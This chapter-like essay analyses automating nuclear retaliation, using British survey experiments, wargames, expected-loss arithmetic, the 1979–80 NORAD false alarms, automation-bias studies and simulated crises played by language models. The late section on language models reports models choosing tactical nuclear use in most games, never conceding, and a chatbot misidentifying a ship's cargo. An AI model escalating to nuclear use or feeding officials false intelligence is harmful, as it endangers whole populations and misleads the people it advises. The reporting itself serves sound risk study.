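A threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack on one's own country is fairly believable even when humans decide whether to fire. Leaders whose cities have been destroyed have much less to lose by retaliating, and they may be angry enough to do it regardless. Nuclear threats are hardest to believe when a state makes them over something less than its own survival, such as an ally's territory or land it has just conquered.

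### Testing the idea on the public and on MPs

Schwartz and Horowitz tested a threat of this kind in three experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

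In the first experiment, one group read that Putin would make the final decision. A second group read that he had announced a completely automatic response, in which a computer would make the final decision. Under this system, Russia's artificial intelligence would launch a nuclear weapon if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that Putin had given the order. The second group also read that the automatic system "has been turned on".

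The second experiment left out the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real automatic system might include an override. The third used this milder wording with 117 members of Parliament. Because there were so few MPs, each read both versions, in random order.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 800 UK adults, September 2023 | About 1,060 UK adults, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
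| Perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39 percent either way |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower with automation | No significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation |
| Perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

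In the first study, automation nearly doubled the share of participants who strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, from 10.9 to 20 percent. But 42 to 47 percent supported crossing it, depending on which threat they had read. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call the changes in attitude "meaningful but modest".

No effect appears in all three studies. The public consistently found the automatic threat more believable, but only the version with stronger wording made them clearly less willing to defy it. The MPs were less willing to defy the threat but did not find it more believable. This fits poorly with the theory that people back down because they believe the threat.

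Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have made the same best guess about both threats but felt less sure of it with the automatic one, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. A person who is very unsure about a possible catastrophe may prefer to avoid the risk altogether. Alternatively, MPs may have thought voters would more easily accept their backing down if they could point to an unprecedented machine. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and chance is a third possibility. The *p*-value of about 0.02 is respectable, but the MPs answered questions about three outcomes and only this one showed a difference.

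If the first explanation is right, it would also apply to other new and frightening things, and the effect might fade as people got used to the machine. If the second is right, automation would give a government an excuse to do what it already wanted. Neither explanation requires Putin's threat to have become more credible.

The MPs' answers about accidents are also worrying. The public thought an automatic system more likely to fire by mistake, but the MPs did not. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may have more faith in the testing a country would do before using such a system. That faith might make them too willing to adopt one.

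Making the threat automatic did Russia less political harm than Schwartz and Horowitz expected. It did not significantly increase support for military spending or reduce support for nuclear disarmament, compared with the threat under human control. Either threat may have alarmed people so much that automation could make little further difference. Another group in *Out of the Loop* read a vaguer threat that did not explicitly mention nuclear weapons. People who read the automatic threat were more in favour of military spending and less in favour of disarmament than this group. The vague threat was also less believable than either explicit one, so Putin could gain some credibility by explicitly mentioning nuclear weapons, even without automation.

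The hardest part of making such a threat is convincing others that the machine exists and is switched on. The scenario removes this difficulty by having participants' own intelligence agencies confirm both. In a real crisis, the agencies might disagree or say only that Russia claims to have such a system.

The two threats differ in their triggers and public announcements as well as in who decides. Under human control, Putin's red line is the use of missiles or aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. The automatic system reacts to any NATO missile launch it detects, or to the deployment of strike aircraft, which NATO might order as a precaution. Some participants may have thought nuclear war more likely under the automatic system because its trigger was broader. The automatic version also adds a public announcement by Putin, and public announcements are themselves a way of tying hands.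 A better test would keep the trigger and the number of announcements the same.

### What players did in wargames

Wargame players have hours to argue about what to do, while survey respondents give an opinion after a few minutes' reading. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran the same game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of Our State, a nuclear-armed country disputing a border region with the equally strong Other State. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in the region and threatens to use any means, including nuclear weapons, to hold it. In the second, Other State invades and mobilises its nuclear forces.

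The teams read different scenarios about cyberattacks on nuclear command and control. Some had a cyber weapon that would probably stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons. Some learned that Other State had such a weapon against them. Some were in both positions and some in neither.

In the game, having a vulnerable command system did not tempt teams to strike first, although many scholars had expected it to. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9 percent did in the second, all of them teams that had the cyber weapon. But many of the vulnerable teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by predelegating authority or automating the launch. Some also wanted to frighten Other State by telling it they had done this. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another would let lower-level commanders retaliate after a nuclear attack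 or a successful attack on the command system. A third would announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, could retaliate on its own authority if Other State used nuclear weapons or if Our State lost the war.

These players turned to automation as a deterrent without anyone suggesting it, so real governments might be tempted too. The game could not show whether automation would deter an opponent, because the teams had no live one, but its other results give reason to doubt it. In the second scenario, 82 percent of the teams that had the cyber weapon but no vulnerability used it on Other State's command system, as did 92 percent of the teams that had both the weapon and the vulnerability. If Other State's forces had been set to retaliate automatically after such an attack, most of these teams would have started a nuclear war.

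An explicit warning might have held them back. But the vulnerable teams knew that Other State could do the same to them, and nearly all of them went ahead. Many players thought of a cyberattack as covert and less provocative than an air strike. A team that expects its attack to go unnoticed will not be deterred by a machine that reacts to attacks.

Yuna Wong led a RAND study of automation in a conventional conflict. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), she says the question was whether a conflict can escalate at machine speed if decisions are made at machine speed. In the study's scenario, China was the strongest power in the region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and everyone had autonomous weapons.

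RAND found that the players used their autonomy settings as signals of resolve. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research foundation, Japan and the United States sent one such signal in the game by holding a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their warships' missile defences set to full autonomy. China only watched the exercise, and then blockaded a Japanese port instead. China's response is what one would expect if nobody had doubted that the ships would defend themselves. But China may also have had other reasons for leaving the ships alone, and a single game can't settle the matter.

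China's artificial intelligence ordered a single destroyer to carry out the blockade, and the Americans could not see the point of it. After the blockade failed, China sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship and shot down unmanned aircraft that were hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, and China responded with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets. Wong recalls that the first human deaths made it "a different game".

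RAND concluded that manned forces may deter better than unmanned ones. This fits Schelling's theory that a country can commit itself by putting people in danger. His example is the Chinese Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek, who moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island close to the Communist-held mainland. Evacuating them under fire would have been so difficult that they would have had to fight, and the United States would probably have had to help. The British-led NATO force in Estonia makes NATO's promise to defend the country more believable in much the same way. It still leaves governments free to decide how to respond, including whether to use nuclear weapons.

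### What an automatic threat would have to achieve

A simple calculation shows how much better at deterring an automatic threat would have to be. Suppose a country threatens nuclear war if a rival seizes a disputed territory. Its expected loss is

*q × (P + r × W)*

where *q* is the chance that the rival challenges the threat by seizing the territory, *P* is what the territory is worth, *r* is the chance that a challenge leads to nuclear war, and *W* is what the war would cost the country.

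Suppose losing the territory counts as a loss of 10 and nuclear war as a further loss of 1,000. With a human in control, suppose the rival challenges the threat half the time and 1 percent of challenges lead to war. Each challenge then carries a loss of 10 for the territory and an expected loss of 10 from the risk of war, so the overall expected loss is 0.5 × (10 + 10) = 10. With an automatic system, every challenge leads to war. Even if the rival challenges it only 20 percent of the time, the expected loss is 0.2 × (10 + 1,000) = 202, about 20 times as much. The automatic system has the lower expected loss only if the chance of a challenge falls below about 1 percent.

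These numbers are invented, so the table changes them one at a time. The last column gives the chance of a challenge at which the automatic and human threats would do equally well.

| Change to the example | Expected loss, human control | Expected loss, automatic threat challenged 20% of the time | Break-even chance of a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 202 | 1% |
| The rival challenges the human threat 90% of the time | 18 | 202 | 2% |
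| Nuclear war costs 100 | 5.5 | 22 | 5% |
| A human would go to war in 10% of challenges | 55 | 202 | 5% |
| The machine launches in only 10% of challenges | 10 | 22 | 9% |
| The territory is worth 500 | 255 | 300 | 17% |
| A human would go to war in half of challenges | 255 | 202 | 25% |

Automation does better only in the last row, which is hardly plausible because a rival facing an even chance of nuclear war would be unlikely to seize the territory as often as half the time. In the row above, the two kinds of threat do almost equally well, because the country would lose something worth half as much as avoiding a nuclear war. A government that fears for its survival may therefore find automation tempting even if it has calculated the risks sensibly.

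The British experiments suggest a much smaller effect than the automatic threat would need. If the chance of a challenge fell by nine points, as MPs' support for crossing Putin's line did, it would go from 50 to 41 percent and the expected loss would be 414. Support in a survey isn't the same as the probability that a government will act, but the gap between this effect and the one needed is far too wide for that difference to matter much.

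An automatic threat also creates more risk than is needed to deter a sensible rival. Suppose the rival values the territory as much as the country making the threat does, and would lose as much in a war. With a 1 percent risk of war, the rival gains 10 by seizing the territory and expects to lose 10 from the war, so it breaks even. At 5 percent, its expected loss is 50, five times the gain. Raising the risk from 5 to 100 percent mainly affects rivals who have misjudged the danger or don't believe the warning, and whose challenge would then be certain to start a nuclear war.

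The calculation so far assumes that the machine never fires on a false alarm. If it did so in 1 percent of crises, the automatic threat would lose 10 from false alarms alone, as much as the human-controlled threat loses in total. At any higher rate, the automatic threat would be worse even if no rival ever challenged it.

### Proving that nobody can intervene

Schelling thought an automatic threat could be reasonable if the Soviet leaders understood the consequences of breaking the rules and had control over themselves. He doubted that the first condition could be met, because they would expect the Americans to think again and find a way to give them "one more chance".

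A rival would have to believe that the machine exists, that it can launch real weapons, that it is on, and that nobody can stop it. Spies, intercepted messages and construction records may help confirm the first three. A test like the Soviet rehearsal of 1984 can show that a system is able to launch a missile. But no test can show that nobody can stop the machine, because a line of code might disable it, someone might cut a cable, or a general might have quietly told his staff to ignore it.

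Schwartz and Horowitz think a state would be very unlikely to share its source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Even if the state did share it, the enemy would have no way of knowing whether the state was using that code or had since changed it.

The rival would also have good reason to suspect a bluff. Suppose, in the earlier example, that claiming to have an automatic system reduces the chance of a challenge from 50 to 40 percent. If the claim is true, the expected loss is 0.4 × 1,010 = 404. If it is false and a human is still in control, the expected loss is 0.4 × 20 = 8, which is less than the original 10. The bluff deters the rival just as well, but a challenge leads to a loss of 20 instead of 1,010. Any leader who understood this would lie, so a rival who also understood it would give the claim little weight.

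Schwartz and Horowitz accept that states may have an incentive to bluff about removing humans, but give several reasons why a rival might believe the claim anyway. A leader who is losing a war may be desperate enough to automate. An autocrat who doesn't trust his own officers may prefer a machine. A leader who announces the system risks his reputation, since people will doubt his later claims if this one proves false. The autocrat is the least convincing example, because he may not trust the programmers either.

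They also argue that the rival doesn't have to be certain the claim is true, because a reasonable chance may be enough to make it consider backing down. That is probably right, but it is a better argument for bluffing or being deliberately vague than for building the machine. Reagan's policy on launch on warning relied on this kind of uncertainty.

A doomsday machine is most dangerous when it is real but the rival thinks it is a bluff. In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has installed such a machine but not yet announced it when a rogue American officer orders an attack. In an excerpt published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW, the former RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg points out that a single bomb then sets off the machine. Announcing it earlier would have helped only if the Americans had believed the announcement and could have controlled the officer. A government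 can't always control its own forces, and neither side can call off the machine while that government tries to regain control.

A rival that does believe the claim may look for gaps. Putin's machine in the British experiments watches for missiles and strike aircraft, so NATO might send troops and artillery instead. Making the machine respond to more kinds of attack would close such gaps, but it would also make the machine easier to set off by accident. The rival could also try to disable the system before it was switched on, or build one of its own. If both countries had automatic systems, neither could hold back once its system was triggered.

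Schwartz and Horowitz want nuclear-armed states to agree a treaty against automatic launch, although they concede that compliance would be extremely hard, if not impossible, to verify. An inspector looking for a forbidden automatic mode would have much the same problem as a rival looking for a hidden off switch, because either could be a small change to software that foreigners are not allowed to see.

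## Estimating the risk of firing by mistake

Threatening automatic retaliation is worthwhile only if the system would very rarely fire on a false alarm. Nobody has measured how often that would happen. The closest evidence is a count of the American warning system's alarms in 1979 and 1980, when people decided how to respond to each one.

### Eighteen months of warnings

The count comes from *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980). American satellites and radars sent data to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. Three other command posts, including those of Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, received some of the data directly and the rest through NORAD.

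When the data looked unusual, duty officers at the four posts held a *missile display conference* to work out what it meant. If the threat might be real, a *threat assessment conference* brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A *missile attack conference* would have brought in the president. For each stage, the table shows how often a machine would have fired if it had held authority at that stage.

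| Stage | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 | How often a machine would have fired |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conference | 3,703 | About seven times a day |
| Missile display conference on a possible threat | 147 | About twice a week |
| Threat assessment conference | 4 | Every four or five months |
| Missile attack conference | 0 | Never |

There was no attack, so every one of these launches would have been a mistake. The top row overstates how often a machine would fire by mistake, because some routine conferences only dealt with changes to the sensors, and no engineer would let a missile launch just because a satellite had detected a heat source. The bottom row understates it, because people had always stopped the process before it reached that stage.

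A better test is to imagine a machine that launches whenever a command post's screen shows missiles heading for the United States. It would have fired on 9 November 1979 and on 3 and 6 June 1980. It might also have fired on 3 October 1979, when a radar picked up a falling rocket body and reported a launch and an impact. That is at least two mistaken launches a year.

### How people recognised the mistakes

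On 9 November 1979, NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow got into the live warning display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for such tests, but the request failed for lack of funds. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. The alert lasted six minutes, according to Borning's *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987).

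The next serious alarm began at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, when a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to start their engines. The screen went blank, then showed land-based missiles, and after a while the Pentagon's screen showed submarine-launched missiles too.

Within minutes, the officers at all the command posts had decided that the data were wrong. According to Hart and Goldwater, they had three reasons: the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern expected in a real attack, and different command posts were receiving different numbers.

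The cause was a 46-cent chip in the equipment that turned NORAD's findings into messages. To test the lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip had begun replacing some of the zeros with 2s. The fault came back on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

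The officers were lucky in June that the chip produced nonsense. The November simulation was designed to look like a Soviet attack, and the same false picture appeared at several command posts, so two of the three checks that raised doubts in June would have supported the false warning in November. Only the third, the check against the sensors, could still have given them reason to doubt it.

Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, recounted a false alarm that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, had described to him. Brzezinski received a call at three in the morning reporting 250 Soviet missiles. A second call put the number at 2,200. He was a minute away from telephoning Carter when a third caller told him that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive places these calls in November 1979, but the hour and the figure of 2,200 fit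 the June fault at least as well.

One of the four threat assessment conferences was prompted by a real missile launch, not faulty equipment. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, to train its troops, and the data on one of them suggested an unusual path. More sensitive satellites would not have prevented this alarm, because the missiles were real, but better tracking might have ended it sooner.

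The Soviet Union had false alarms as well. On 26 September 1983, three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow. New early-warning satellites reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more, and the computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as burning rocket engines.

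Petrov later said he judged the warning false because nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he distrusted the new system and the ground radars showed nothing. By his own account, he thought the odds that the warning was real were about even. His first reason was weaker than it sounds, because an attack meant only to kill the leadership might well begin with a handful of missiles. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have dismissed the warning even if he had endorsed it. But a machine programmed to launch on a satellite warning rated highly reliable would have launched.

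### How often an alarm is real

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, and a warning system detects 99 percent of attacks. Suppose also that it raises a false alarm once in 100 years on average, which is far better than the record of 1979 and 1980. In 100,000 years there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them and raise 1,000 false alarms. Only 99 of its 1,099 alarms, or 9 percent, would be real.

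In general, the share of alarms that are real is

*A × D ÷ (A × D + F)*

where *A* is the yearly chance of an attack, *D* is the share of attacks that the system detects and *F* is the number of false alarms a year. Raising *D* to 100 percent makes almost no difference. Cutting false alarms to one in 1,000 years would bring the share up to half, and so would an attack ten times as likely. With two false alarms a year, as in 1979 and 1980, only about 1 alarm in 2,000 would be real. Nobody knows the true value of *A*, but these examples leave little hope that any plausible value would make a single alarm trustworthy.

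A 9 percent chance of an attack is ample reason to start bombers' engines. It would also justify firing a conventional interceptor, if a wasted missile were the worst that could happen. But a nuclear interceptor fired on every such alarm would explode when there was no attack ten times out of eleven, and retaliating on every such alarm would be an unprovoked first strike just as often.

### What a second sensor adds

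Suppose that a radar checks every satellite alarm and wrongly confirms only one false alarm in 1,000. In the same 100,000 years, it would confirm 98 real attacks and one false alarm, so 99 percent of confirmed alarms would be real. But requiring confirmation would mean missing one more attack and waiting longer. Borning notes that the radars might not detect a land-based missile until about 15 minutes after launch, halfway through its flight. A president who waited for them would lose most of the time that launch on warning allows.

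Shared faults would undo much of this improvement, as they would with the algorithms in an American dead hand. If one false alarm in ten has a cause that triggers both sensors, both will report about 100 false alarms as well as the 98 real attacks, and about half of the confirmed alarms will be false.

The satellites and radars worked independently but shared NORAD's computers, and both of the serious American alarms in 1979 and 1980 arose there, after the data from different sensors had been combined. Until NORAD added a display in 1980, its officers could not see what they were sending to the other command posts. Strategic Air Command could check the warning only because it had a direct line to some of the sensors. A modern system that merges all the data before showing it to anyone would remove that check, unless its designers kept the separate lines.

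In a crisis, warnings with unrelated causes can seem connected. Borning gives an example from 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet leaving the Black Sea. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were escorting Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that the four reports together might set off NATO's war plan, which called for a massive nuclear attack.

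When one side prepares its forces in response to a false alarm, those preparations can alarm the other side. On 3 June 1980, after a false warning, about 100 American B-52 crews started their engines and a command aircraft took off in the Pacific. If the Soviet Union had noticed and readied its own forces, American sensors could have detected this, which would have seemed to confirm the original warning. The Pentagon saw no such reaction. When a reporter asked about the danger, an assistant defence secretary declined to answer.

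It is hard even to tell whether an alarm deserves more trust in a crisis. Suppose the chance of an attack rises to 1 in 100 for one month. If false alarms stay as rare as in the first example, an alarm that month has a 92 percent chance of being real. But jamming, damaged radars and conventional missiles in the air might raise the chance of a false alarm to 1 in 20, and an alarm would then have only a 17 percent chance of being real. The officers on duty would not know which false-alarm rate applied.

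### Whether modern AI changes the numbers

AI could plausibly reduce false alarms. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, points out that early-warning systems are already semi-automated, and that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information. A system that holds thousands of routine conferences in 18 months collects many examples of harmless events that look slightly like missiles. A model trained on these examples might dismiss most such events correctly, which would give officers more time for the strange cases.

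Software could also compare every outgoing warning with the raw sensor data. That would have exposed the faulty chip at once, though such a check does not require AI. NORAD's repairs included standard error-checking codes and a new format for the test messages.

As with Golden Dome, the examples do not include a real attack, so engineers would have to simulate one. The November 1979 alarm would have been an especially hard case for a model trained this way, because the false data came from a simulated attack, which is what the model would have learned to recognise.

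A model's stated confidence is little protection against a situation its designers did not think of. According to Borning, NORAD's warning system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty on 5 October 1960 because a radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon. Modern engineers account for the moon, but they will have overlooked other situations.

Testing cannot establish the risk either. By the same arithmetic as for Golden Dome, showing that a system raises fewer than one false alarm in 1,000 years would take about 3,000 years of testing without a false alarm. Its owners could run many copies on recorded data, but the recordings would contain only problems that had already happened.

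Governments keep some of their use of AI for this secret. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that at the Pentagon nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warns that AI is entering nuclear systems before the safety rules are ready. Both could be right, and it is not safe to treat intelligence analysis as separate from nuclear decisions.

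*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an incident in spring 2026 in which American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after a report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air when, shortly before the operation, officials looked into the report and found that an analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. The account rests on four anonymous sources. People made every decision, but most of them were relying on the chatbot without knowing it.

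### How much people trust machines

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for this bias. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Some of the advice, chosen at random, was wrong.

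People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. In the AI condition, the estimated chance of switching answers was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. These figures include people who were right to switch, so they are not error rates.

A follow-up with future officers is more relevant to warning centres. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, against 9 percent for the public. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 percent. Cadets also gave more attention to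 whether the adviser had been well tested than to whether it was human.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. Officers rejecting real warnings that often would be a serious problem, but the figure is probably misleading because the study seems to count every round with AI advice, including those in which a cadet already had the same answer as the AI and had no reason to switch. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there would be about 524 such rounds, which is close to the 516 trials in the study.

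Cadets may have resisted bad advice because of their training, but they also differed from the public in other ways and took the test in 2025, three years after the public did. The task was also easier than judging a missile warning, because participants could check the AI's advice against a picture, whereas an officer in a bunker sees only what the sensors and computers provide. The AI in the experiment was often wrong, which gave people good reason to doubt it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when a machine is consistently accurate. This supports the concern about operators whose warning system has been correct day after day.

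Another danger, besides bias, is that AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis, as Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*. An officer with three minutes to judge an alarm may be better off with two independent readings than with a long, fluent summary.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

No government has proposed letting a chatbot launch nuclear weapons, but officials may ask one for advice after an alarm. Researchers have therefore tested how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave in imaginary crises.

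In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 changed most when a game had a deadline, crossing the tactical nuclear threshold in every game with a deadline and in 17 percent of those without. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not fully explain the change. Still, a president facing incoming missiles has only minutes to decide, and a model that looks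 cautious in an unhurried test may not be cautious then.

The program also simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's choice with a more aggressive one. It informed only that player, so the opponent could not distinguish an accident from a deliberate move. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of the games. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times, twice because accidents escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices.

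A larger study found much more restraint. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. They asked every version of each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but chose to threaten their use in 8 to 22 percent.

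Part of the gap comes from what each study counted. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. A player with a 2 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would do so in about 28 percent of games, which is still far below Payne's results. The rest of the gap may come from the format. Payne's models had a game to win against an opponent who kept pushing, whereas those in the benchmark gave one recommendation at a time. Neither study had people play the same scenarios, so the results don't show whether the models were more reckless than a human adviser would be. Models released since then may also behave differently.

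Jensen and colleagues also found that the models gave inconsistent advice, which matters as much as how aggressive they are on average. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

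Asking the same model twice does not give an official an independent second opinion, because two matching answers may share an error. If the answers differ, the official learns only that the first was partly due to chance.

### Counting human mistakes as well

People fire by mistake too, as the crew of the Vincennes and the Patriot crews in Iraq did. They can also fail to respond to a real attack, but we can learn almost nothing about that risk from the record of 1979 and 1980, because every alarm was false and an officer who ignored them all would have been right. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had recognised the June data as false, and asked whether they could have dealt with a real attack that followed it. An enemy could try to exploit this by causing false alarms for weeks before attacking.

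The table compares people and machines using the earlier numbers. It assumes that an officer rejects 99 percent of false alarms but also dismisses one real attack in five.

| Who decides | Launch by mistake | Real attack gets no prompt response |
|---|---|---|
| Machine with one sensor | Once in 100 years | Once in 100,000 years |
| Officer with one sensor | Once in 10,000 years | Once in about 5,000 years |
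| Machine with two independent sensors | Once in 100,000 years | Once in about 50,000 years |
| Machine with two sensors, one false alarm in ten shared | Once in 1,000 years | Once in about 50,000 years |

Replacing the officer in the second row with the machine in the first would prevent about one failure to respond every 5,000 years but add about one mistaken launch every 100 years. That would be worthwhile only if failing to respond promptly were at least about 50 times as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. For a country with missile submarines at sea, failing to respond promptly is much less bad than starting a nuclear war by mistake. A ship cannot wait to respond, so the same officer's one-in-five failure rate could be a good reason to automate its gun.

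The machine in the third row does better than the officer on both counts. If anyone could build it and prove that it worked, the case for keeping a person would be much weaker. But proving it would take about 300,000 years of operation without a false launch, and the fourth row shows what happens if the sensors share a few faults. An officer who reviews the machine's alarms needs only modest reliability to make a large difference. About 300 surprise drills without a wrong call would show that the officer catches 99 percent of false alarms like those in the drills, although no drill can reproduce the fear a real alarm would cause.

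## Guarding against irrational or impulsive use

An officer who catches false alarms can stop a country from retaliating against an attack that never happened, but can do little about a president who orders a nuclear strike in a rage. Both dangers fall under what the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the always/never rule, under which nuclear weapons must always work on a proper order and never without one. The two aims conflict because most safeguards against an unwanted launch can also prevent a wanted one. For example, a lock that stops a rogue officer also stops a loyal one who hasn't received the code.

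In his 1992 book *Guarding the Guardians*, Feaver contrasts *assertive* control, which keeps authority at the top and favours "never", with *delegative* control, which spreads authority and favours "always". Fear of losing the leaders pushes a government towards delegation, as it pushed Eisenhower. Whether that makes unwanted use more likely depends on how the unwanted use would begin. There are four main dangers:

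- **A rash leader** orders a strike out of anger, panic, illness or drink.
- **A rash or frightened subordinate** fires without an order.
- **A crew acts on bad information**, such as a forged order or a false report of war.
- **A machine carries out an order** that the people who gave it no longer want.

| Danger | If a captain receives the authority | If a machine receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Rash leader | Much the same, though a leader who knows that others can retaliate has less reason to hurry | Worse, because nobody further down can refuse |
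| Rash or frightened subordinate | Worse, because more people can fire | Better, unless someone tampers with the machine |
| Crew acting on bad information | Usually worse, because a ship knows less than headquarters about whether a war is on | Worse, because the machine can't doubt its data in ways nobody programmed |
| Machine carrying out an unwanted order | No change | Worse |

A president who delegates to a captain can still order a strike, so delegation adds the captain's possible mistakes to the president's. Delegating to a machine removes the danger of a frightened officer but makes the other three dangers worse.

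Leaders are also most likely to be rash in the situations where nuclear decisions tend to arise. Durkalec, Péczeli and Radzinsky (2022), in *Nuclear decision-making, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies*, expect a nuclear crisis to grow out of a regional conventional war. A leader might then face five or more decisions in close succession, from whether to make a nuclear threat to whether to escalate to all-out war. They point out that people accept bigger gambles to avoid a loss than to make an equal gain. A leader losing a war might therefore take a nuclear risk that he or she would have rejected before the war.

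### The president's sole authority

The rule that only the president can order a nuclear strike began as a restraint on the military. In the summer of 1945 the Army had orders to drop atomic bombs on Japan as they became ready. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Harry Truman ordered the Army not to drop any more atomic bombs without his express approval.

The rule guards against a rash general by relying entirely on the president's judgment. The vice-president, the defence secretary and Congress cannot veto the order. The code that the president reads out confirms the president's identity but does not test whether the order makes sense.

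In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. His question was fair, but launch crews shouldn't be the ones to answer it. Two officers underground can't judge the president's state of mind, and if every crew tried, an enemy might doubt that the missiles would ever be fired. Any check on a rash president has to come from people who deal with the president directly.

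Some American officials have improvised a check on the president's power to order a nuclear launch. In Richard Nixon's last weeks in office in 1974, his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the White House. In January 2021 General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reminded officers in the Pentagon's command centre that the launch procedures included him. Neither man had the legal power to block an order. A country can't count on having such a person in the job, and a general who quietly holds up a president's orders undermines civilian control of the military.

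Refusing a nuclear order is legally possible but untested. At a Senate hearing in November 2017, General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, said that the military could refuse an illegal one. When a senator asked what would happen next, Kehler said he didn't know.

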